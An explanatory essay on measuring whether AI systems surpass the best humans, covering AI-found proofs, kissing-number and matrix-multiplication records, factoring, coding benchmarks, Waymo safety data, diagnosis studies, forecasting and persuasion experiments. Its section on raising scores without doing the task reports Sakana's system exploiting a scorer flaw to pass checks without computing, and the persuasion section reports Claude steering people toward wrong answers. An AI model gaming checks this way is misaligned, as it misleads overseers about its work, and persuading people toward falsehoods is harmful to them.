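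Mathematicians disagree about how much of this work will remain theirs. Gasarch predicts that people will eventually read the proofs, correct them where necessary and write enlightening versions. He also mocks the complaint that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, saying that most mathematicians do the same. Moshkovitz can imagine a "heavenly" future for people with vision and creative ideas, with AI to check and carry out those ideas. Alpöge, who calls the Riemann result the loss of a guiding light, credits Claude with one of the most surprising ideas in the proof, which suggests that AI could take over some of the creative work too.

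People posed the problems in all five results, so the results are little evidence of how well machines choose problems. Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (January 2025) anticipated that referees would have more time to decide whether a theorem deserved publication once programs could check proofs. There is still no formal check for that decision, so any claim that machines make it better than people do rests on the judgement of those same people.

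### How close is P versus NP?

Experts also disagree about what machines will prove next. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Nearly all specialists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he feels for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". A day earlier, Fortnow had called the problem "far out of reach for man or machine".

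Fortnow argues that a technique that shows the limits of circuits of additions and multiplications need not work for logical circuits. VP ≠ VNP concerns computation with additions and multiplications alone, and ordinary computers, which can manipulate individual bits in any way, may be far more powerful. For example, one can quickly find out whether the formula of a small circuit of additions and multiplications is always zero by trying random numbers, but finding out whether a simple logical circuit always outputs "false" is as hard as any problem in NP.

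Aaronson's confidence comes more from the run of recent results. OpenAI produced a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is greater than 2, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. That is a reason to distrust old estimates of difficulty, including his own. But it is a weaker reason to expect a proof of P ≠ NP soon, because the problems that machines solve first are probably the ones that existing techniques can reach, and Fortnow objects that no existing technique reaches P versus NP.

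The two men agree more about whether P ≠ NP than about when it will be proved. Aaronson originally put the probability that it is true at 97 per cent. He lowered it to 95 when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how hard such problems are, and raised it to 96 after the proof that VP ≠ VNP. He gives no date for a proof. On 19 November, the day before Alpöge released an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

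## Problems whose solutions can be scored by a computer

A proof checker such as Lean can only accept or reject a proof, but for many other problems a computer can also measure how good a solution is. It can count the spheres in a packing or the operations in an algorithm, or time a program. It can also check a factorization by multiplying the factors. Scoring usually takes seconds, even when a good solution takes people decades to find.

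Such a score can measure solutions that beat the human record as well as those that fall short of it. If the best known packing has 592 spheres, a valid packing with 593 is better, whether a person or a machine found it. As with open conjectures, the human record is also a rough baseline for the best human performance.

### How the search works

In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite programs to raise their scores. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scorer. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, describes the loop that follows:

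1. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes a change to the code.
3. AlphaEvolve runs the new program, and the scorer checks and grades the result.
4. Correct programs with high scores go into the database, and the loop starts again.

AlphaEvolve keeps several separate populations of programs, or the best program of each kind (long and short ones, for example), because a program that scores modestly now may lead to a better one later. If it kept only the top scorers, its database would soon fill with near-copies of one program. The system can work even if most of the model's proposals are useless, because the scorer discards them, though they still use computing time.

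People still do much of the setup for the search. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The search loop is easier to reproduce, and *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

### The kissing number in 11 dimensions

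The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, as anyone can check with coins. In 1694 Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed whether it was 12 or 13 in three dimensions, and mathematicians needed more than two centuries to prove that it is 12. They know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

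The record in 11 dimensions stood at 582 spheres for about 40 years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov found an arrangement of 592 in 2022. AlphaEvolve then raised it to 593 (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The next improvements came from EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents with different owners submit solutions to public scorers, read one another's solutions and discuss them. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents made these improvements.

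An arrangement is either valid or not, which gives a search program no hint about how close it is. EinsteinArena therefore fixed the number of spheres, at first 594, and scored the amount of overlap. For spheres of radius 1:

penalty = sum over all pairs of max(0, 2 − distance between the two centres)

Two spheres whose centres are 1.9 apart add 0.1 to the penalty, and a valid arrangement has a penalty of exactly zero.

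The early submissions got stuck at a penalty of about 0.156. One agent then found a quite different arrangement with a penalty of 0.0119, and others refined it. An agent called KawaiiCorgi replaced the penalty with a smoother function that was easier to minimise, and cut the error from about 10<sup>−10</sup> to 10<sup>−50</sup>. This was still not a solution, because the rules forbid any overlap. But most of the numbers describing the angles between spheres were almost whole numbers, so the agent rounded them, which produced a valid arrangement of 594 spheres.

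Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the result, and the same method reached 600 spheres fairly easily. The arrangements from 594 to 600 all shared 496 spheres, which suggested an underlying structure. A search through a wider family of exact coordinates then produced 604. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* that another system of cooperating agents, the Station, had also found exact arrangements of 604. The table of records that Cohn and Li (2024) maintain in *Improved Kissing Numbers in Seventeen Through Twenty-One Dimensions* lists 604 as the best known arrangement and 868 as the proven upper bound.

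### How a theorem limits the headroom

An arrangement shows that a number is possible, but to rule out a larger number, mathematicians need an argument that covers every possible arrangement.

One such argument starts from the directions in which the spheres lie, seen from the centre. Two spheres do not overlap if the cosine *t* of the angle between their directions is at most ½. Take a function f(t) that is never positive for *t* between −1 and ½, and let *a* be its average over the whole sphere. For certain polynomials with a positive *a*, adding up f over all ordered pairs of N directions, including each direction paired with itself, always gives at least N²a. In a valid arrangement, only the N pairs of a direction with itself can add anything positive, and each adds f(1). So N²a ≤ N × f(1), which means

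N ≤ f(1) / a

In eight dimensions, the polynomial f(t) = (t + 1)(t + ½)²t²(t − ½) has f(1) = 9/4 and a = 3/320, so the number of spheres N is at most 240. An arrangement of 240 spheres is already known, so no machine can beat the best human result on this problem.

In 11 dimensions the bound is much looser. The best human arrangement has 592 spheres, a machine found one with 604, and no arrangement can exceed 868. The headroom above the human record is therefore between 12 and 276 spheres, and machines may have used all of it or as little as 4 per cent. Most recent improvements in upper bounds come from a stronger version of the argument that considers three points at a time, and further progress seems to require larger groups, according to *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025).

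People have made larger improvements in nearby dimensions. In dimensions 17 to 21, Cohn and Li beat records from 1967 by between 3.5 and 12 per cent, compared with the machines' 2 per cent in dimension 11. They noticed that changing the number of minus signs in the older construction's coordinates from even to odd made room for more spheres. Their proof needs no computer calculation. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues' research system set records in 19 higher dimensions, but none beat the previous record by more than 1 per cent, and in dimensions 25 and 27 the gain was a single sphere.

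A new record on a leaderboard may not beat the best human result. Bianchi and colleagues report new best results on 11 of EinsteinArena's problems. On one of them, related to the prime number theorem, the agents raised AlphaEvolve's score from 0.921 to 0.995, but the organisers had chosen that problem because people already knew much better solutions than AlphaEvolve's.

### Matrix multiplication

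People have long looked for faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). The schoolbook method for two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the 4×4 count to 49.

| Year | Multiplications for 4×4 | Where the method works | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 49 | Everywhere | Strassen |
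| 2022 | 47 | Only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 | DeepMind's AlphaTensor |
| 2025 | 48 | With complex numbers | AlphaEvolve |
| 2025 | 48 | With ordinary fractions | Dumas and Pernet |

The last line is a human improvement on a machine's result. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas and Pernet (2025) found a symmetry of the problem that turns the complex-number version of the algorithm into one that needs only fractions. They did the same for AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 one, which had lowered the number of multiplications from 66 to 63.

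An algorithm that uses fewer multiplications can still be slower if it needs many more additions. A version in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, or 252 in total. The schoolbook method uses 64 multiplications and 48 additions, or 112. The new method therefore saves work only when each entry is itself a large matrix, because multiplying large matrices takes far more work than adding them. Applied recursively, it takes about n<sup>2.79</sup> steps for n × n matrices, compared with n<sup>2.81</sup> for Strassen's algorithm.

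Theorems also limit how much improvement is possible here. In 2003 Markus Bläser proved that no method of this kind can multiply 4×4 matrices with fewer than 34 multiplications, so the best possible count is between 34 and 48, or 47 in the special arithmetic. For very large matrices, people had lowered the exponent to about 2.3713 by 2024, with methods that save work only on matrices too large for any computer. OpenAI's proofs that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, beat that result and cannot be improved on.

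Expert opinion had been a poor guide to how much improvement was possible. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2. The proof that it is 9/4 is 111 pages long, and a proof checker has verified part of it, according to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

### Factoring records

Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors. Finding the factors is hard, which is what protects the encryption scheme RSA, and the company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of numbers as a factoring challenge. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest of these that anyone had publicly factored had 829 bits (binary digits). That month the record was broken twice in 16 days, as PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Eric Lu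 of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude.

A number with 896 bits is about 10<sup>20</sup> times larger than one with 829, but it is not nearly that much harder to factor. For a number N, the work that the best known method requires grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)<sup>1/3</sup> × (ln ln N)<sup>2/3</sup>)

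By this estimate, the new record needed six to seven times as much computing as the old one. The 2020 team used about 2,700 core-years, the work of one processor core running for 2,700 years. Six years of hardware improvements could account for much of the difference.

The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors, rather than inventing a new way to factor numbers, and ran it on idle machines. People directed them, chose the target and had access to the hardware. The records reflect a combination of human direction, machine programming and available computing power. They are good evidence that agents can do difficult engineering quickly. To show that agents are better at it than the best humans, someone would have to give a team of specialists the same machines and the same few weeks without agents. Nobody had broken the record for six years, but that may be partly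 because few people thought it worth the expense.

### Programs scored against expert code

Scientific programs allow a more direct comparison, because experts have often written a solution to the same task. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) describes a test with 100 scientific coding tasks. Each agent started with a working program and had up to 12 hours to edit or replace it, using development data. Hidden test cases determined the final score, and the agent won a task if its program scored higher than an expert's.

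| Model | Tasks on which it beat the expert solution |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67 |
| Grok 4.7 | 61 |

Claude won by more than five points on 72 tasks, so most of its wins were not narrow. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the difference between 86 and 81 could easily be chance.

The baseline for each task is a single expert solution, which is not necessarily the best that people can do. Scientists usually write a program to get a result and stop improving the program when it is good enough. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), another new benchmark, has the same limitation because it grades most of its tasks against code released with research papers. To establish a best-human baseline, the testers would have to pay leading specialists to compete for the highest score, with the same data and 12 hours.

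Coding agents that all produce correct programs can still be ranked by how fast those programs run. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tested how well 16 agents could speed up programs in 32 tasks, and each agent produced correct programs for at least 26 of them. GPT-6.1 Terra was correct on all 32 but scored 37.9 per cent, while Kimi K3 was correct on 28 and scored 42.5 per cent, because the score also rewards speed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 67.4 per cent, and its programs ran at least twice as fast as the originals on more than two-thirds of the tasks. The results do not show how much a human specialist would have sped up the same programs.

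### Programming contests

Contests provide the strong human opponents that these tests lack. Entrants in heuristic programming contests write programs for problems with no known best solution, such as planning routes for many robots, and a computer scores the results. Unlike an exam, these contests have no perfect score for the best entrants to reach.

In July 2025 the Japanese contest organiser AtCoder invited 12 of the world's best heuristic programmers to a ten-hour final in Tokyo. An OpenAI model came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who scored about 10 per cent more. In December 2025 an agent from the company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular four-hour contests against about 800 people, the first win by a machine in the series. That win is weaker evidence than a win in the final would have been, because the problem may have suited the agent and some of the strongest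 people may not have entered.

Both contests took place before the release of the current models, which are much better at programming. AI systems had already reached the maximum score in conventional programming contests, where a solution is either right or wrong. At the 2025 world final for university teams, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11.

### Raising the score without doing the task

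The main weakness of automatic scoring is that a search can raise the score in ways its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for how little clutter is visible and could earn that reward by hiding things in the wrong cupboards.

In February 2025 Sakana AI published results from its AI CUDA Engineer, which used a loop like AlphaEvolve's to write faster programs for graphics processors. The company reported that many of these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Outside programmers tried one with a reported 150-fold speed-up and found it was about three times slower than the standard version. The system had found a flaw in how the scorer handled memory, which let some programs pass the correctness check without doing the calculation. Sakana AI acknowledged the problem and made its scorer stricter.

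Outsiders found the fault because the speed-up was implausibly large and they could run the public programs with their own scorer. A false gain of 10 per cent would have attracted less attention.

Mathematical scorers can fail in a similar way. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so it cannot distinguish spheres that overlap by 10<sup>−50</sup> from spheres that just touch. After the launch, EinsteinArena's organisers had to rewrite the kissing-number scorer to calculate with 80 digits, and they repeatedly strengthened other scorers against invalid solutions. They also publish the scorers' code, which lets agents search it for flaws but also lets everyone else do so.

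A mathematical scorer is easier to repair than a scorer for programs because it measures exactly what people want to know. Once exact arithmetic confirms that no two of the 604 spheres overlap, the arrangement is known to be valid. A program is scored on a sample of inputs, and it can do well on those but fail on others. The hidden cases in the scientific coding test guard against programs that merely fit the development data, but they cannot reveal a fault that none of them triggers.

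## Outcomes that arrive later: driving, medicine, forecasting and persuasion

A computer can score a sphere packing in seconds, but it takes longer to learn whether a driver is safe, a treatment works or an argument has changed someone's mind. Chance heavily affects the evidence, which often shows only the results of the choice somebody made, not of the alternatives.

### The missing counterfactual

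A programmer can put a chess engine back into an earlier position and have it play a different move. A doctor can't take a patient back to Monday and try another drug. Statisticians call the outcome of the choice that nobody made the counterfactual. For a single patient, the effect of a new treatment is

effect = outcome with the new treatment − outcome with the usual one

and nobody ever observes both terms. Hurricane forecasts avoid this problem because a storm takes the same path whatever anyone predicts.

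Comparing patients who received a drug with those who did not can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 20 to 15 per cent among severely ill patients and from 2 to 1 per cent among mildly ill ones. There are 1,000 patients of each kind, and doctors give the drug to 900 of the severely ill and 100 of the mildly ill. Of the treated patients, 13.6 per cent die, against 3.8 per cent of the untreated. The drug lowers the death rate in both groups but appears to raise it overall, because doctors gave it mostly to the severely ill.

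A randomised trial supplies the missing comparison by letting chance decide who gets the drug. The two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so the untreated group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated group without the drug. In the example, 8 per cent of the treated patients would die and 11 per cent of the untreated. The trial measures the average effect but can't identify which patients the drug saved, and it requires many patients if the outcome is rare.

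### Waymo's crash record

The best-documented comparison in driving comes from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and did not use random assignment. Waymo reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They were involved in about 180 injury crashes, 82 per cent fewer than the just over 1,000 predicted for human drivers over the same distance from the company's benchmark. They were involved in about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 predicted. These counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

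Waymo has to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had on those miles. It starts from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates, and counts only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so the company gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because the US road-safety agency estimates that 32 per cent of them are not reported to the police. Waymo, by contrast, must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury.

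Without the correction for unreported crashes, which is the easiest part of the comparison to distrust, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower.

The unit of measurement could also distort the comparison. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile for both its own cars and human-driven ones. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo does not adjust for the time of day because the mileage records are annual averages.

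| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. The company's large percentage lead in San Francisco comes mostly from the city's high human crash rate, since Waymo's cars did slightly better in Phoenix. The overall figure of 82 per cent therefore depends on where Waymo operates.

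An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general finding. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin they had more. Waymo had only just begun to drive there, and the institute also counted crashes without injuries, so the Austin result does not contradict the later one in the table.

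### Better than which drivers?

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This makes it the right benchmark for deciding whether Waymo's cars make a city's streets safer, which the company describes as its purpose. But beating it doesn't show that the cars are better than the best drivers, or even better than sober, attentive ones.

In an analysis of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than people driving newer cars, so the age of the cars explains little of its lead.

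Attention probably explains more. Waymo's researchers built a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. In a 2022 study, they reconstructed a small set of fatal crashes and simulated what this driver would have done in place of the person who had to react to someone else's mistake. The attentive driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent. That gap is much smaller than the software's street record might suggest. No real person is attentive all the time, so the model is also a higher standard than actual human driving.

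Crash records can't identify the best human driver. At the benchmark rate, a person driving 13,500 miles a year would have an injury crash about once in 265,000 miles, or once in 20 years. At Waymo's rate, it would be about once in 110 years. Someone with a spotless lifetime record may be an extraordinary driver or a fairly ordinary one who has been lucky. Individual drivers don't travel far enough to be ranked the way chess players are. Pooling data from many careful drivers would help, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

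Waymo's remaining room for improvement is also unknown. At intersections it had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark, so it has little left to gain there. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and these make up nearly half of its total. Even a perfect driver would have some of these crashes, because another driver can hit a car from behind however well it is driven.

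### Failures that an average hides

Analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are also too rare to compare with those from human driving yet. At the US rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles would produce only about three, so Waymo does not publish a separate result for fatal crashes.

The published rates exclude freeways, where Waymo had problems. In November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. According to Fortune, Waymo said there had been no collisions, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported that one of the faults had no fix yet.

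None of these events changes an injury rate calculated for ordinary streets up to June. Even on those streets, a crash rate leaves out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. It is also a poor guide to faults that many cars share. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but one flaw in Waymo's software can affect the whole fleet, so a fleet could have an excellent average for years and then have many crashes in a week.

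### Diagnosis against a confirmed answer

Medical diagnosis is easier to score than driving because each case has its own answer. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. The company's announcement, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), accompanied the results. 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that MAI-DxO was right in 83 per cent of very hard cases. Physicians who could use textbooks and search the internet were right in 36 per cent, and physicians without such help in 22 per cent. On more typical cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians scored 47 per cent.

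*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test, which is built from 304 consecutive case reports published in the New England Journal of Medicine between 2017 and 2025. The journal selects these cases for their difficulty and for what doctors can learn from them.

1. The physician or program sees two or three sentences about the patient, such as that a woman of 29 has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil.
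2. They ask questions or order specific tests. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full file and reveals only the finding requested.
3. If the file lacks the result of a test, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the test was a false trail.
4. They commit to one diagnosis. A second model, the Judge, compares it with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale and accepts a 4 or 5, which means that treatment would hardly change.

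MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. One ranks the possible diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests and one checks for mistakes. The researchers also estimated the cost of every test, so that participants could not appear skilled just by ordering all of them.

Two language models run this measure and could have introduced errors. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that gave away the diagnosis. When physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the Judge on five, four of which it had graded too strictly. The system did equally well on the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended, so it probably had not memorised the answers.

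The human scores are the weaker side of the comparison. In the 2025 version, 17 primary-care doctors and four hospital generalists attempted the 56 recent cases. They averaged 20 per cent, and the best reached 41. They could not search online, where they might have found the published cases, and they spent less than 12 minutes per case. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the test had deprived the doctors of textbooks and colleagues and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions. The 2026 study partly addressed this objection by letting physicians use references, which raised their score by 14 points. The original conditions had therefore exaggerated the machine's lead.

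It still compares the system with generalists. As 박 notes, hospitals send cases like these to specialists or a team. Nori and colleagues doubt that any one doctor could master the full range, and ask whether a hospital team would be the fairer comparison. A team would be impossible to beat on these 304 cases, because a case has a published answer only if doctors eventually found it, often with more time and more tests. The test can show that a machine finds the answer sooner or more cheaply than people do, but it can't include a disease that no doctor has ever recognised.

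A confirmed diagnosis is a firmer standard than a doctor's opinion. The answer to a hard case is usually based on a biopsy, a laboratory culture or the later course of the illness, so a system can get credit for identifying a disease that most doctors would have missed. But in ordinary emergency cases, the system is often scored against the discharge diagnosis, which may be only the last doctor's conclusion.

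The hard cases also include no healthy patients. A system that diagnosed a rare disease in every patient with a headache might do well on these cases but cause great harm in a clinic, where most headaches go away on their own.

In another study, published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the information available in the real records of 76 emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was correct or nearly correct in 67 per cent of cases and physicians in 55 per cent, a difference of about nine patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a case in which the model correctly suggested that lupus, a disease of the immune system, was causing a patient's heart symptoms.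 A doctor who took no part in the study told the broadcaster that it is still unclear whether such a model improves care.

### Why better treatment is harder to recognise

A diagnosis can be checked against a fact, because a tumour is either there or not, whatever anyone decides to do about it. Treatment advice is harder to judge, because a patient who recovers after following it might have recovered anyway, and no one can observe what would have happened without it.

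Manheim points out that doctors would reject advice that looked wrong to them. The further a system's advice departs from what experts believe, the harder it also becomes to get evidence from trials that it is right, because ethics committees allow doctors to assign patients at random only when experts are unsure which treatment is better. If every specialist considered a recommendation dangerous, no committee would let anyone test it on patients, at least not without a long series of laboratory and animal studies first.

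Old records are an imperfect substitute for testing a program's advice on new patients. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues trained a program called the AI Clinician on the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give doses close to the program's recommendations. This is encouraging, but doctors may depart from the usual doses mainly when a patient is already doing badly, which would produce the same pattern even if the program's advice were worthless. Records also can't show how well a treatment works if doctors never give it, and a superhuman adviser would differ from doctors most in recommending such treatments.

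### Trials that counted patients

Some medical AI has passed the stricter test. In 2024 researchers in Taiwan reported a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients. A program read the patients' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and in one group it alerted doctors when a patient looked likely to die. Within 90 days 3.6 per cent of that group had died, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. That is about one fewer death for every 140 patients, a difference too small for any one doctor to notice. The uncertainty range for the reduction only just excluded zero.

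A larger trial, of more than 100,000 women in Sweden, addressed the problem of cancers that no doctor can see on the scan. Either two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual, or an AI program estimated the risk, marked suspicious areas and sent most scans to a single radiologist. The AI-supported procedure found 29 per cent more cancers at screening. The higher number could mean more harmless growths, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, the kind that screening is supposed to catch. The final results, published in January 2026, were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the new procedure was no worse and required far less work from radiologists.

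Both trials compared doctors who had a program's help with doctors who did not. They show that the programs are useful, which matters more to patients than whether a program alone could beat the best cardiologist or radiologist. Testing that would require a trial in which a program assessed some patients without a doctor.

A system can outperform doctors without helping them much. In another randomised trial from 2024, physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written cases and those without it 74. GPT-4 working alone did considerably better than either group, but the physicians who had access to it made little use of it. One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?*, an essay from the same period, likewise suggests that human judgement may make some complex diagnoses worse. MAI-DxO has not yet had a test of this kind. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case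 Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes, and Microsoft is starting a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess.

### Forecasting events with the Brier score

Forecasts of elections, wars or prices can be checked without a counterfactual, because the event either happens or does not. But good forecasters give probabilities, which are hard to judge from a single outcome. A forecast that gave an event a 70 per cent chance may still have been the best possible one if the event does not happen.

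The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

Brier score = average of (p − o)<sup>2</sup>

Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 80, 30 and 60 per cent, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average, 0.163, is the score. A lower score is better. Perfect foresight would score 0, and answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25.

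Forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance gets the best expected score by saying 70. If the chance really is 70 per cent, that expected score is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and nobody can do better on average. For most world events, nobody knows how much of the uncertainty is unavoidable, so nobody knows how much room there is to improve on the best forecasters.

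It takes many questions to distinguish a forecaster's skill from luck. Suppose each event in a series has a true chance of 70 per cent, and one forecaster always says 70 while a rival always says 60. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by only 0.01 per question on average, while the difference on a single question is either a gain of 0.07 or a loss of 0.13. It takes around 340 independent questions before the better forecaster's lead would typically be twice its standard error. Elections held every few years are too infrequent to provide that many, and 340 questions about the same election would hardly be independent.

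Forecasting has a well-established group of top human performers. Philip Tetlock's research team ran large public tournaments in the 2010s and named the most accurate participants, about 2 per cent, "superforecasters". Many of them continued to forecast well in later years, so luck does not explain their results. They are a much stronger best-human baseline than a sample of experts, because they were selected by the same measure now used to compare them with machines.

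ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests people and models on events that have not happened yet, so no answer can be in a model's training data. In its first results, from 2024, superforecasters scored 0.096 (lower is better) and the best model scored 0.122, about the same as the general public's 0.121. In October 2025, on scores adjusted for question difficulty, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected from the rate of improvement that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The models it had tested are now far out of date, so the best models may well match or beat superforecasters by the end of 2026.

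Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and some models could see the market price. A model that copies the price will score well without much judgement of its own. As with official hurricane forecasts, the test then measures a person or machine together with the other forecasts they could consult.

The main limit on measuring forecasting skill is the wait for outcomes. Questions that resolve within weeks produce scores quickly, but skill at those may not carry over to a forecast for 2050, which nobody can score for decades. Until then, evaluators can only check whether it contradicts the same forecaster's other predictions. Conditional forecasts also raise the problem of counterfactuals again. If an adviser predicts that a tariff would cause a recession and the government drops the tariff, nobody can observe whether the prediction was right, which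 is one reason policy and long-term strategy are so hard to score.

### Persuasion in randomised experiments

Persuasiveness looks like a matter of taste, and experts disagree about which speeches are good. Yet researchers can measure it without judging a single argument. They ask people how far they agree with a claim, perhaps on a scale from 0 to 100, assign them at random to talk with a machine, a person or nobody, and then ask again:

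effect = average change after the conversation − average change without it

The group that has no conversation shows how much opinions would have changed anyway. Participants are randomly assigned to talk to the machine or a human, so a difference between the two effects can't come from systematically pairing the machine with more gullible people.

One Useful Thing cites a finding that people were 87 per cent more likely to come round to an AI debater's view than to an average person's. Such figures need care because they often refer to odds. In an experiment published by Francesco Salvi and colleagues in 2025, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64.4 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. Those odds, 64.4 to 35.6, are 81 per cent better than even, but the same result is only 14 percentage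 points above an even split. Without the personal details, GPT-4 did about as well as the humans.

Those humans were ordinary people with little reason to try hard. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid their human persuaders a bonus for succeeding. The persuaders chatted with people taking a quiz and tried to steer them towards an answer, sometimes the wrong one. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, about 7.6 percentage points more often than they followed the paid humans. Claude was more persuasive whether it argued for the right answer or a wrong one.

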